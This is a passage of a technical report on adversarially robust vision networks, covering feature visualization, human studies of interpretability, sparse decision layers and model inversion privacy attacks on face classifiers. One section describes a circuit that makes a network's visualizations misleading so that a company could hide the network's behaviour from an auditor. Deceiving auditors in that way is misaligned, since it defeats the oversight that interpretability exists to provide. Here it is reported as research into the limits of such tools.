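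The finest component alone can represent any image, so the decomposition excludes nothing. It changes which image the search finds. If $g$ is the gradient with respect to the pixels, a plain step of size $\eta$ changes the image by $\eta g$. Ignoring the tanh function, a step on the components changes it by

$$\eta\sum_r U_rU_r^\top g$$

The 1 by 1 component has one value per colour, which contributes to all 50,176 pixels. Its derivative is the sum of the gradients of all those pixels, and changing it moves all of them together. For the same gradient, the search therefore brightens the whole image at least 50,176 times as much as a plain step would, while it barely amplifies the finest patterns. The two-pixel search favoured $p$ by the same mechanism. This mechanism counts as a regularizer in the broad sense, and Fort and Whitaker call it a prior.

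Fort and Whitaker compared their full method with partial versions of it. Plain pixel search gave the usual noise, averaging over models and altered copies of the image introduced some structure, and only the full method gave coherent pictures. For the prompt "a photo of a volcanic eruption in Iceland", four runs produced four different but recognizable volcanoes. The decomposition into coarse and fine patterns contains no information about volcanoes, so the subject must come from CLIP. The pictures' natural look is weaker evidence about CLIP. Fort and Whitaker point out that the strengths of coarse and fine patterns in their images follow the distribution typical of photographs, but the decomposition already strongly favours coarse patterns. For many pictures, they also added prompts that encourage polished rendering or discourage written text.

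The method also reconstructed the main content, colours and layout of photographs from embeddings of only 512 values. These are selected examples without reconstruction scores, and some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Even so, they show that recognizable images don't require robust training, as the inversions of a standard AlexNet in *Deep Image Prior* had already suggested. Plain pixel search may still need robust training, since Fort and Whitaker's own plain search failed on standard CLIP. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses their method because images from unconstrained searches can exploit quirks of one model and transfer poorly to others.

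Fort and Whitaker did not run their method on a robust encoder, though they suggest that robust models might generate images better. In the closest comparison, Croce and colleagues averaged over altered views, which narrowed but did not close the gap between standard and robust CLIP encoders. However, their search did not include the multi-resolution decomposition.

*Implicit Inversion turns CLIP into a Decoder* (D'Orazio, Briglia and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. It generates images from CLIP, without retraining the model, by representing the image as a small network whose layers handle different frequencies. It also uses an adversarially robust initialization to stabilize the search.

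## Whether the visualizations help people understand a network

A person may recognize stripes in a feature visualization and still be unable to predict which photographs will excite the neuron. The neuron might respond to zebras but not to fences, or also respond to something the picture does not show. Engstrom and colleagues showed that activation maximization on a robust network gives recognizable pictures, but whether these pictures help people predict what a neuron will do is a separate claim. To test it, researchers need to compare people's predictions with the network's actual activations.

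### Predicting which photograph excites a unit

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran such an experiment on the intermediate layers of Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet) in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Each unit they studied was the average of one filter's responses over all positions in the image.

In each trial, a participant saw two photographs and had to pick the one that excited the unit strongly. The other excited it very weakly. Nine reference images with very high activations and nine with very low ones appeared beside the photographs, except in a control condition that had no references. The references were either ImageNet photographs or feature visualizations made with the regularized method of Olah and colleagues. Ten people took part. The margins in the table are two standard errors.

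| Reference images | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| none | close to 50% |
| feature visualizations | 82 ± 4% |
| photographs | 92 ± 2% |

The visualizations clearly helped, but ordinary photographs, which Borowski and colleagues had intended as a simple baseline, helped more. If participants either knew the answer or guessed, an accuracy of $a$ means they knew it in a fraction $2a-1$ of trials, which is 64% for visualizations and 84% for photographs. When participants chose correctly, they were about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs and more often very confident.

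In a further experiment, 23 people were 91% accurate with photographs and 72% accurate with visualizations under the same conditions. Experts did no better than lay people. With a single strongly activating reference image instead of eighteen references, accuracy was 73% for photographs and 64% for visualizations. In the first experiment, accuracy was only slightly higher for units selected as easy to interpret than for randomly chosen ones, and the difference was not statistically significant, so hand-picking units can't explain much of the visualizations' success.

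Photographs arguably have an unfair advantage as references because the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people mainly want to know how a network behaves on natural images. That is reasonable, but participants may succeed at this task without learning what activates the unit. Someone who sees nine birds among the references can pick the test image with a bird without knowing whether the unit responds to feathers, beaks or blue sky.

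### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

Feature visualizations should have an advantage for identifying the cause of an activation, because a search that starts from noise should not add things that merely accompany the feature in photographs. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* by asking people to predict the effect of covering part of a photograph with a patch.

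In one experiment, participants saw two copies of a photograph that strongly excited a unit of Inception-V1 and had to say which copy excited the unit more. Each copy had a square of 90 by 90 pixels covering part of it, placed where it reduced the activation most in one copy and where the activation stayed highest in the other. The experiment covered 18 units, and 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk completed each of five conditions.

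Workers were right in 60% of trials without any references and in 67% with feature visualizations. Photographs, a mixture of photographs and visualizations, and photographs blurred everywhere except in one important patch each gave an accuracy of 66% to 67%. Every kind of reference helped slightly, but the visualizations had no measurable advantage over the others.

Simple rules that ignore the references did almost as well. Choosing the copy in which the main object remained more visible scored 63%, as did choosing the copy whose patch covered the less varied area. The workers' low scores were probably not due to lack of effort, because two of the researchers, who knew the task well, scored at most six points higher.

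The task has limits. A patch of fixed size and shape may miss part of the relevant feature or cover several features, and the two copies sometimes excited the unit by similar amounts. Accuracy tended to be higher when the difference was larger. These limits may have lowered all the scores, but they do not obviously explain why visualizations would lose their expected advantage.

### A robust network among nine

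Both experiments used a standard network. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with nine networks, including a standard and an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The others were GoogLeNet, three newer convolutional networks, a vision transformer, and two networks trained as part of CLIP models.

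The study drew 84 units at random from many layers of each network. For each network and type of reference, at least 63 Mechanical Turk workers passed the quality checks, so 30 different people judged each unit. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the checks.

With photographs as references, workers were right in about 80% of trials for all nine networks, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. The comparison using feature visualizations left out the two vision transformers, for which there was no generally accepted visualization method. With visualizations, workers did significantly better on the robust ResNet-50 than on the standard ResNet-50 and every other network except GoogLeNet. Even for the robust network, photographs helped far more than visualizations.

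Robust training therefore seems to make visualizations more informative as well as better looking. But it appears to improve the visualizations more than it clarifies the units' meanings. If the units had clearer meanings, people should also find it easier to predict their responses from photographs, and the networks differed little on that test.

Zimmermann and colleagues conclude that neither scale nor the training scheme makes units easier to interpret. That conclusion fits the results with photographs but understates the robust network's result with visualizations, which they call a substantial and significant improvement over the standard ResNet-50.

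GoogLeNet may have done well partly because researchers developed feature visualization mainly on that network. Settings chosen for it worked less well on others, so Zimmermann and colleagues adjusted the two most important ones for each unit, which were the number of steps and the weight of a term that rewards differences among that unit's images. They chose the largest weight at which the images still excited the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. They could not revisit every other choice in the method.

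The study also did not directly test the 2019 visualizations. Engstrom and colleagues used plain gradient ascent on neurons in the penultimate layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues built on Olah and colleagues' regularized method and sampled units throughout the network. None of the three experiments tested whether unregularized pictures from a robust network help people predict its neurons' responses.

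The successful predictions concern photographs at the extremes of a unit's range. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for the standard ResNet-50 and a CLIP ResNet-50 with slightly less extreme photographs, such as those at the 99th percentile instead of the very top. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs, and almost to chance when they were visualizations. The sampled units' activations showed no separate peak at the top of the range, which makes it less likely that the harder photographs excited them for an entirely different reason. The researchers did not run this harder test on the robust network, so that network's advantage may hold only for extreme photographs.

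Cost makes it hard to test more networks this way. Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that judging all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. They released their data so that others could develop automatic measures that agree with human judgements.

### Misleading visualizations from robust networks

The unit built by Geirhos and colleagues that responds to feathers but shows a donut is an extreme case of a recognizable picture that supports the wrong prediction. Its wiring is simple. Let $D$ and $F$ be the activations of the donut and feather units, and let $E$ be 1 for a photograph and 0 for an image from a visualization search. The new unit computes

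$$A=\max(0,\,D-kE)+\max(0,\,F+kE-k)$$

where $k$ is larger than any activation. With $k=100$, $D=7$ and $F=3$, the result is 3 for a photograph and 7 during a visualization search. A company could use such a circuit to hide a network's behaviour from an outside auditor who relies on visualizations.

The circuit works whenever a classifier can tell the two kinds of image apart. Geirhos and colleagues took the classifier they had trained on visualizations from Inception-V1 and tested it, without retraining, on visualizations from an adversarially trained ResNet-50. It was still right 99.19% of the time, so robust training does not remove the difference that the circuit relies on. The classifier was just as reliable when they turned off the random transformations in the search, at least for the network they tested.

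Their other manipulation uses filters that respond only above the range of activations that photographs produce. It was harder to apply to the robust ResNet-50, where the activations from visualizations and photographs were closer together and some photographs excited a unit slightly more than its visualization did. Geirhos and colleagues had to lower the threshold to the 99th percentile of the activations from photographs. They could then make all the visualizations in a layer look nearly identical, while accuracy fell from 63.92% to 63.78%.

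The smaller gap favours robust networks, because a visualization that excites a unit about as much as a strongly activating photograph is better evidence of the unit's ordinary behaviour than one that drives it far beyond its normal range. The manipulation is weaker evidence against robust networks than it may appear, because Geirhos and colleagues report the manipulated network's accuracy only on unaltered photographs. The added filters might have made the network vulnerable to attack, and then it would no longer be an example of a robust network with misleading visualizations.

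### Comparing visualizations with photographs inside the network

Few people will meet a network that someone has built to deceive them. For ordinary networks, Geirhos and colleagues devised a check based on the idea that a good visualization of the "cat" unit should excite much the same earlier units as photographs of cats do. For every layer, they measured the rank correlation between the activations produced by two images, and calculated

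$$\frac{s_{\text{vis}}-s_{\text{diff}}}{s_{\text{same}}-s_{\text{diff}}}$$

Here $s_{\text{vis}}$ is the average correlation between visualizations and photographs of the same class, $s_{\text{same}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of the same class, and $s_{\text{diff}}$ is the average correlation between photographs of different classes. The score is 1 if visualizations correlate with photographs of their class as strongly as those photographs correlate with one another, and 0 if they correlate no more strongly than photographs of different classes do.

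Geirhos and colleagues ran the check on ten randomly chosen classes of Inception-V1, with ten visualizations for each. The score was near zero through roughly the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. The low scores therefore extended to middle layers, whose units are thought to respond to parts of objects. Differences confined to early layers might be harmless, since a visualization can lack the textures and lighting of a photograph and still show the right object.

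The unfamiliar look of the visualizations probably doesn't fully explain why their activations differ from those of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues repeated the comparison with photographs from NINCO, a dataset of objects outside the ImageNet classes. Except in the last few layers, two photographs of the same NINCO class still produced more similar activations than a visualization and a photograph of the same ImageNet class did.

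They published this check only for Inception-V1. Running it on a standard and a robust ResNet-50, with and without regularizers, would show whether the robust network also processes its recognizable visualizations more like photographs. However, a visualization could pass the check and still mislead people. For example, if a unit responds to grass and its visualization shows a realistic cow on grass, people may think that the unit detects cows.

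### What the strongest and weakest responses leave open

Geirhos and colleagues also asked what a visualization could guarantee in principle. Suppose the search works perfectly and finds the image $x_{\max}$ that gives a unit's strongest response, $f_{\max}$, and the image $x_{\min}$ that gives its weakest, $f_{\min}$. Someone who knows only these images and responses wants to predict the response $f(x)$ to a new image $x$. If they always guess the midpoint, $(f_{\max}+f_{\min})/2$, they will never be wrong by more than half the range.

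No method can guarantee a smaller error without more knowledge of the unit. Over a gradual change from $x_{\min}$ to $x_{\max}$, one possible unit stays at $f_{\min}$ for the first half and then rises steadily to $f_{\max}$. Another rises to $f_{\max}$ during the first half and stays there. Both units have the same extreme images and responses, but their responses to the halfway image differ by the full range, so any guess for that image must be wrong by at least half the range for one of them.

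The same example shows that we may not even be able to tell whether the response is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Knowing that the function is a neural network does not help, because a small network can compute both units. Knowing that the response only rises along the way does not help either. Showing several strongly activating images instead of one does not solve the problem, because different functions can share all of those images too.

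These results are consistent with the human experiments, in which people predicted responses better than chance. People's expectations may happen to suit many of the units that training produces. The theorem shows only that those expectations fail for other units with the same visualizations, and nobody can tell from the visualizations which kind a unit is. How often ordinary training produces units for which the expectations fail remains an open problem.

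### Whether robust training meets the conditions

A limit on how steeply the response can change would rule out the two example units. The Lipschitz constant $L$ is such a limit. If no pixel value changes by more than $\eta$, the response changes by at most $L\eta$. Geirhos and colleagues prove that even the choice between "closer to the maximum" and "closer to the minimum" has no guarantee when

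$$L\;\ge\;\frac{2\,(f_{\max}-f_{\min})}{\|x_{\max}-x_{\min}\|_\infty}$$

The right-hand side is twice the average slope between the two extreme images, which is also the steepest slope of the example units. A guarantee is possible only if the unit is less steep than this everywhere and the person making the prediction knows it.

Adversarial training brings a network closer to meeting this condition by making it less sensitive to small changes, but the condition is very strict. If at least one pixel value goes from 0 to 1 between the two extreme images, the denominator is 1. A change of up to 4/255 per pixel value, a common limit in adversarial training, would then have to change the unit's activation by less than $2\times4/255$, or about 3%, of its entire range for every possible image.

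Adversarial training doesn't impose such a rule on individual neurons or on images far from the training data, and it leaves the value of $L$ unknown, so it makes the condition easier to approach but doesn't ensure it. Even if a unit met the condition, we might be able to predict only which extreme its response is closer to, not its value.

A weaker relation between simplicity and understanding may still hold in practice. Geirhos and colleagues started visualization searches from photographs, measured how much the gradient turned from one step to the next, and compared this with human interpretability scores that Zimmermann and colleagues had collected in 2023 for 84 units of Inception-V1. Units whose gradient turned less during the first steps were easier for people to interpret, with a rank correlation of −0.36. The relation weakened over longer searches, and the distance between the search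 path and a straight line showed no relation to the scores. Geirhos and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

Qin and colleagues' alternative to adversarial training penalizes departures from linearity near the training images, so it would allow a more direct test of whether locally linear units are easier to understand. If they are, people should predict the responses of a network trained with this penalty better than those of an otherwise similar network trained without it.

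### Robust neurons as detectors of recurring errors

A neuron can be useful even if no picture fully explains it, because its activation can be used to sort photographs. In *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction*, Singla, Nushi and colleagues (2020) used neurons this way to look for visual attributes whose presence or absence is associated with a network's poor performance. They took the attributes from the representation of a separate robust network, whereas earlier methods relied on crowd workers to label them in the photographs.

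Suppose, for example, that a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 car photographs wrong, and that 60 of these errors fall among the 150 photographs to which one robust neuron barely responds. The error rate is 40% in that group and less than 5% in the rest. If the photographs with the highest activations suggest that the neuron responds to wheels, an engineer can suspect that the classifier often fails when no wheel is visible and collect more such photographs.

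Singla and colleagues also developed a method for visualizing the extracted features and tested how well people understood them. They report that on ImageNet the procedure found important kinds of failure, that the visualizations helped people understand the features, and that the results can help engineers with debugging.

Using a separate robust network avoids part of the objection that people can learn little about a standard network from a robust network's pictures. The method uses the robust network only to describe the photographs, and the errors come from the classifier under examination, which can be a standard one. However, the method finds only associations with the errors, not their causes. Photographs without visible wheels may also be close-ups or poorly lit, and the classifier may fail for one of those reasons. Covering the wheels in photographs that the classifier gets right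 would be a better test of the cause.

### Core and spurious attributes

An attribute is core if it belongs to the object being classified and spurious if it only tends to appear with that object. For example, if most of the cows in the training photographs stand on grass, grass predicts "cow" well, but it doesn't help a classifier recognize a cow on a beach. Core and spurious attributes can predict the label equally well in the training set, so a person has to decide which is which.

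Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, used the neurons of a robust network to make it practical to identify core and spurious attributes in a large dataset. Through studies on Mechanical Turk, they annotated these attributes for part of the ImageNet training set without collecting new photographs. They intend the dataset for debugging classifiers and developing ones that rely on core attributes. For instance, a researcher could alter the annotated grass in photographs of cows and check whether a classifier still recognizes the cows.

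Deciding whether an attribute belongs to the object is easier than predicting a neuron's activation. A worker who sees that a neuron responds to the background can call it spurious without knowing whether it responds to the colour of the grass or its texture. The experiments by Borowski, Zimmermann and their colleagues therefore do not show that this kind of annotation fails. A neuron that responds to several different things would still be hard to label, because a single label such as "spurious" would be right for some of the photographs that activate it and wrong for others.

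### Fewer neurons per decision

Understanding individual neurons is of limited use if every decision depends on thousands of them. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, each of the 1,000 logits is a weighted sum of 2,048 activations. Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, kept the representation but fitted a new last layer in which most of the weights are zero. They used the elastic net, which in its usual form minimizes

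$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(WR(x)+b,\,y)\big]+\lambda\Big(\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\|W\|_F^2+\alpha\|W\|_1\Big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the classification loss, $W$ contains the weights of the last layer and $b$ its constants. The sum of the absolute weights, $\|W\|_1$, pushes weights to exactly zero, while the squared term keeps the remaining ones small. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer neurons to examine but usually lowers accuracy. If 20 weights remained for a class, someone could look at 20 neurons instead of 2,048 to see what the class's logit depends on.

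Wong and colleagues found that the sparse layers made networks easier to debug, in both vision and language. They ran experiments with people on detecting spurious correlations, explaining misclassifications, and simulatability, which is how well a person can predict a model's output. Borowski and colleagues measured something similar, but for a single unit instead of the model's decision.

The method works with any deep network that ends in a linear layer, so it does not need robust training. Sparsity and robust training can complement each other, because sparsity reduces the number of neurons to interpret and robust training can improve the visualizations of the rest. But with sparsity, a decision depends on only a few neurons, so misreading one can lead a person to the wrong explanation of the whole decision.

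## What privacy attacks show about robust features

A picture that shows what a class looks like can be a privacy problem if the class is a person. A model inversion attack starts from the name of a class rather than a target photograph, so any information it recovers must come from the network's weights or from assumptions about images built into the attack. If robust features are visually meaningful, a robust classifier should reveal more about its training classes under this attack than a standard one.

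### Plain gradient ascent on a class score

*Robust or Private?* (Mejia, Gamble and colleagues, 2019) compared three CIFAR-10 classifiers: a standard VGG-16, a standard wide ResNet and an adversarially trained wide ResNet. The attack used in adversarial training could change each pixel value by up to 10 on the 0 to 255 scale. The adversarially trained network classified 78.5% of validation images correctly, compared with 84.9% for the standard wide ResNet.

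The simplest attack was activation maximization on a class logit, starting from a grey image and constrained only to the valid pixel range. The standard VGG-16 gave sharp lines with only a hint of the class, and the standard wide ResNet gave repeated fragments and checkerboard patterns. The robust network gave clearer pictures, each centred on a single animal or vehicle. For the class "bird", the standard wide ResNet classified the image as a bird after 3 steps, while the robust network took 1,136. Feature inversion shows the same difference between standard and robust networks.

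When the search continued, the bird logit rose to 150 on the standard wide ResNet and 44 on the robust one. The average activations on training data were 11 and 7, respectively, so even the robust network's bird image is far from an ordinary input. When Mejia and colleagues gave that image to the standard network, the bird logit was 21. The standard network evidently responds to the visible bird too, but plain gradient ascent doesn't find it there because meaningless patterns raise the logit much further.

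The other two attacks made assumptions about images. One optimized coarse patterns before fine ones, which greatly improved the pictures from the standard networks but barely changed those from the robust network. The other trained an image generator to produce pictures that the classifier assigned to the chosen class, using CIFAR-10's validation photographs as examples of realistic images. Against the standard networks, the generator learned to add a little noise that caused the classifier to output that class, so its pictures reflected the validation photographs more than the training data.

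### A class's appearance and a particular photograph

A reconstruction can show what birds generally look like without reproducing any bird photograph in the training set. Mejia and colleagues tried to measure how closely reconstructions matched specific training photographs. For each reconstruction, they used the attacked network's features to find the closest training photograph, then computed the pixel distance between the two. The average distance was 82.4 for the robust network, 97.1 for the standard wide ResNet and 132.5 for VGG-16.

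These distances are weak evidence that the robust network reveals individual photographs. A smooth picture tends to be closer, pixel by pixel, to any photograph than a noisy one, even if it copies nothing. The robust network also trained for 200 passes through the data instead of 100 and reached 99.7% accuracy on its training images, compared with 95.7% for the standard wide ResNet. That closer fit could have increased leakage regardless of robustness.

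The reconstructions look more like summaries of a class than specific training images. They show backgrounds that most photographs of a class share, such as sky behind planes and water around ships. Dogs, whose backgrounds vary, mostly appear against a plain contrasting colour, and the lettering on trucks becomes blurred lines. Mejia and colleagues acknowledge that researchers need better measures to tell whether an attack has extracted a specific training image or a trend in the dataset.

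A generic bird gives away little, but in face recognition each class is one person, so the appearance of the class is itself private.

Making a classifier more robust does not always make it leak more. In *Boosting Model Inversion Attacks with Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023) attacked classifiers of handwritten digits using a decoder that turns class probabilities into images. Adversarial training with a perturbation bound of 0.02 made the attack less successful than on a standard classifier, while a bound of 0.3 appeared to make it more successful. With an existing version of the attack, a separate standard classifier recognized 83.9% of the reconstructions from the network trained with the smaller bound and 93.2% of those from the network trained with the larger one. Both networks classified 99.7% of clean digits correctly, so a difference in accuracy cannot explain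 the gap.

### Predicting leakage from robustness

Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026), in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy*, studied the relationship in face recognition networks. They used photographs of 530 celebrities from FaceScrub and 1,000 from CelebA. For each target person, their attacks searched the outputs of StyleGAN-2, a generator trained on other people's faces, for a face that the network would classify as the target. They measured leakage as the share of reconstructions that a separate Inception-v3 classifier recognized as the target.

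The study compared undefended networks with three defences that are supposed to limit how much a network depends on its training images. MID penalizes an estimate of mutual information, BiDO penalizes another measure of statistical dependence, and TL-DMI trains only the later layers on the private photographs. For each network, the expected leakage $\mu$ followed the equation

$$\log\frac{\mu}{1-\mu}=\beta_0+\beta_1A_{\text{clean}}+\beta_2A_{0.0025}+\beta_3A_{0.0005}+\beta_4A_{0.00001}$$

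where $A_{\text{clean}}$ is accuracy on unaltered photographs and $A_\varepsilon$ is accuracy when an attack may change each pixel value by up to $\varepsilon$. Across 18 networks, the pseudo-R², a measure of fit that is 1 for perfect predictions, was 0.952, and the predictions missed the measured leakage by 4.2 percentage points on average. Clean accuracy added almost nothing once the regression included accuracy under attack.

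A close fit is easier to obtain with five coefficients and only 18 networks. The networks also covered a narrow range of robustness. None had undergone adversarial training, and almost all had zero accuracy under perturbations of 8/255. The largest perturbation in the equation, 0.0025, is less than two thirds of one brightness increment (1/255). The regression therefore compares more and less fragile networks, all of which would count as standard in this report.

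Torp and colleagues also intervened directly, by training networks to rely more on fragile patterns. For a photograph $x$ of person $y$ and another person $y'$ chosen at random, they minimized

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L_\theta(x,y)+\lambda\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y')\Big]$$

The second term rewards the network for identifying a nearly unchanged photograph of one person as another person, the opposite of what adversarial training rewards. The researchers trained ten networks and randomly chose half to receive the extra term. Leakage fell from 84% to 6.5%. Because the assignment was random, this is much stronger evidence of the training's effect than the regression was. It does not show whether the faces had become unrecoverable or just harder for that attack to find.

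Two further experiments show that these attacks do not measure memorization of individual photographs. In one, networks memorized more than 99% of randomly shuffled labels, yet the reconstructions were far from the people's real faces. This makes sense, because a class made of different people has no common appearance to recover. In the other, the researchers deleted 97.8% of the pixels from every training photograph, and 59.2% of reconstructions were still recognizable as the right person, compared with 63.4% for an undefended network with similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. The remaining pixels carried enough information to identify the person, and the generator could fill in the rest of a plausible face, which need not look like any one of the photographs.

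### Adversarially trained networks as a harder test

Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026), in *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, tested the regression on a wider set of networks, trained under 13 conditions that included two strengths of adversarial training and several defences that disrupt the gradients an attack relies on. Torp and colleagues had found that the relationship they reported did not hold for such gradient-disrupting defences.

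With the published coefficients, the pseudo-R² on 32 networks outside the original conditions was only 0.317. Adversarially trained networks leaked much less than predicted. One robust ResNet-152 trained on FaceScrub classified 84.8% of photographs correctly under perturbations of 0.0025, compared with 5.4% for the undefended network. The published coefficient for that accuracy is 12.8, so the difference adds about 10 to the log-odds of leakage and raises the prediction close to 100%, but the measured leakage was 43.0%. The highest accuracy at this perturbation in the original regression was 19.4%, so the prediction was an extrapolation far beyond the original data.

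Smith and colleagues then changed how the attack optimizes its reconstructions, while keeping the generator and the attacked networks the same. Measured leakage rose for 25 of the 26 ResNet-152s. On FaceScrub, leakage for NegLS, a defence that disrupts gradients, rose from 10.5% to 69.2%, which means that much of the apparent protection had come from a poorly suited attack. They also added an adversarially trained Inception-v3 as a second evaluation model to identify the people in the reconstructions. The table shows how well the regression predicted leakage for the 32 networks they did not use to fit it. The last column gives the root-mean-square error in percentage points.

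| Coefficients | Attack | Judge | Pseudo-R² | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| published | original | standard | 0.317 | 34.3 |
| refitted | original | standard | 0.598 | 28.1 |
| refitted | adapted | standard | 0.655 | 20.5 |
| refitted | original | robust | 0.701 | 16.4 |
| refitted | adapted | robust | 0.740 | 15.6 |

About two thirds of the rise from 0.317 to 0.740 came from refitting the coefficients on 16 networks, before any change to the attack or the judge. The relationship extends to networks not used in the fitting, including adversarially trained ones, but the error of almost 16 points is much larger than the original study suggested. The relationship is also still a correlation. Training methods that change robustness also change accuracy, confidence and the shape of the gradients, any of which could affect how well an attack works.

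### The choice of judge

The choice of judge affects scores most for the adversarially trained networks. The table compares scores for the same reconstructions from ResNet-152s under the original attack. The last column uses the features of FaceNet, a separate face recognition network, to measure the distance between a reconstruction and the closest training photograph of the person. A lower distance means the two are more alike.

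| Dataset and network | Standard judge | Robust judge | FaceNet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceScrub, undefended | 82.3% | 46.3% | 0.806 |
| FaceScrub, robust, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 67.6% | 93.4% | 0.758 |
| FaceScrub, robust, $\varepsilon=0.031$ | 43.0% | 90.1% | 0.849 |
| CelebA, undefended | 45.9% | 51.8% | 0.852 |
| CelebA, robust, $\varepsilon=0.0025$ | 41.5% | 71.3% | 0.822 |
| CelebA, robust, $\varepsilon=0.01$ | 26.6% | 73.4% | 0.887 |

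On FaceScrub, the standard judge recognized almost twice as many reconstructions from the undefended network as from the more robust one. The robust judge recognized more reconstructions from the more robust network. Smith and colleagues conclude that the usual measure understates leakage from robust networks, because a standard judge can miss visible facial structure and respond to patterns that people cannot see.

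The robust judge could be biased in the other direction. It was trained with the same perturbation bound as the more robust FaceScrub network, 0.031, so the two may have learned similar features. Nanda and colleagues' results for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 show that robust networks can agree on images that people do not recognize. Smith and colleagues treat neither judge as the truth, and the difference between the two judges' results shows how much the outcome depends on the choice of judge.

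The FaceNet results are less dramatic than either. On both datasets, reconstructions from the less robust of the two adversarially trained networks were slightly closer to the real person than those from the undefended network, and reconstructions from the more robust one were slightly further away. With the adapted attacks on FaceScrub, the undefended network's reconstructions were the closest of the three, at 0.712. These distances do not support a large increase in leakage from adversarial training, though FaceNet may itself be biased toward features that standard networks use.

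### What the generator contributes

Mejia and colleagues' results with plain gradient ascent and those of the recent face attacks seem to conflict on how much robustness helps an attacker. The generator used in the face attacks, StyleGAN-2, could explain much of the difference. It produces realistic faces whichever network is under attack, so the realism of a reconstruction is not evidence about the network's features. The network affects only which person the search moves towards.

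In the two-pixel example, suppose that a generator can produce only images in which the faint pattern $q$ is zero. The networks $p+50q$ and $p+0.02q$ then both equal $p$ on every image the search can reach, so an attacker recovers the visible content equally well from either, even though a plain pixel search fails on the first. Real generators also produce fine detail, so they don't remove the difference completely, but they give an attacker on a standard network much of the help that a robust network's gradients would provide.

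Smith and colleagues suggest that robust networks leak more because more of their gradient points in directions the generator can follow. They measured this as

$$\cos\phi=\frac{\|P\,\nabla_xL\|_2}{\|\nabla_xL\|_2}$$

where $P$ keeps only the part of the gradient along those directions. On FaceScrub, the average was 0.144 for the undefended ResNet-152 and about 0.4 for the two adversarially trained ones. But this score predicted leakage poorly, with a pseudo-R² of 0.085 on the held-out networks. The two-pixel networks suggest why. Their scores are 0.02 and 1.00, yet the part of the gradient that the generator can follow is the same for both, so the search can succeed equally well.

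The evidence that fragile features protect privacy is more consistent than the evidence that adversarial training endangers it. Torp and colleagues used their method to push a FaceScrub ResNet-152 towards fragile patterns. The standard judge then recognized 5.8% of reconstructions and the robust judge 4.2%, and the FaceNet distance was 1.225. The adapted attacks did no better. For adversarially trained networks, the three measures give conflicting results, and people were not asked to identify the reconstructions in either face study. A matching test like the one Nanda and colleagues used for feature inversion would show which judge comes closest to human recognition.
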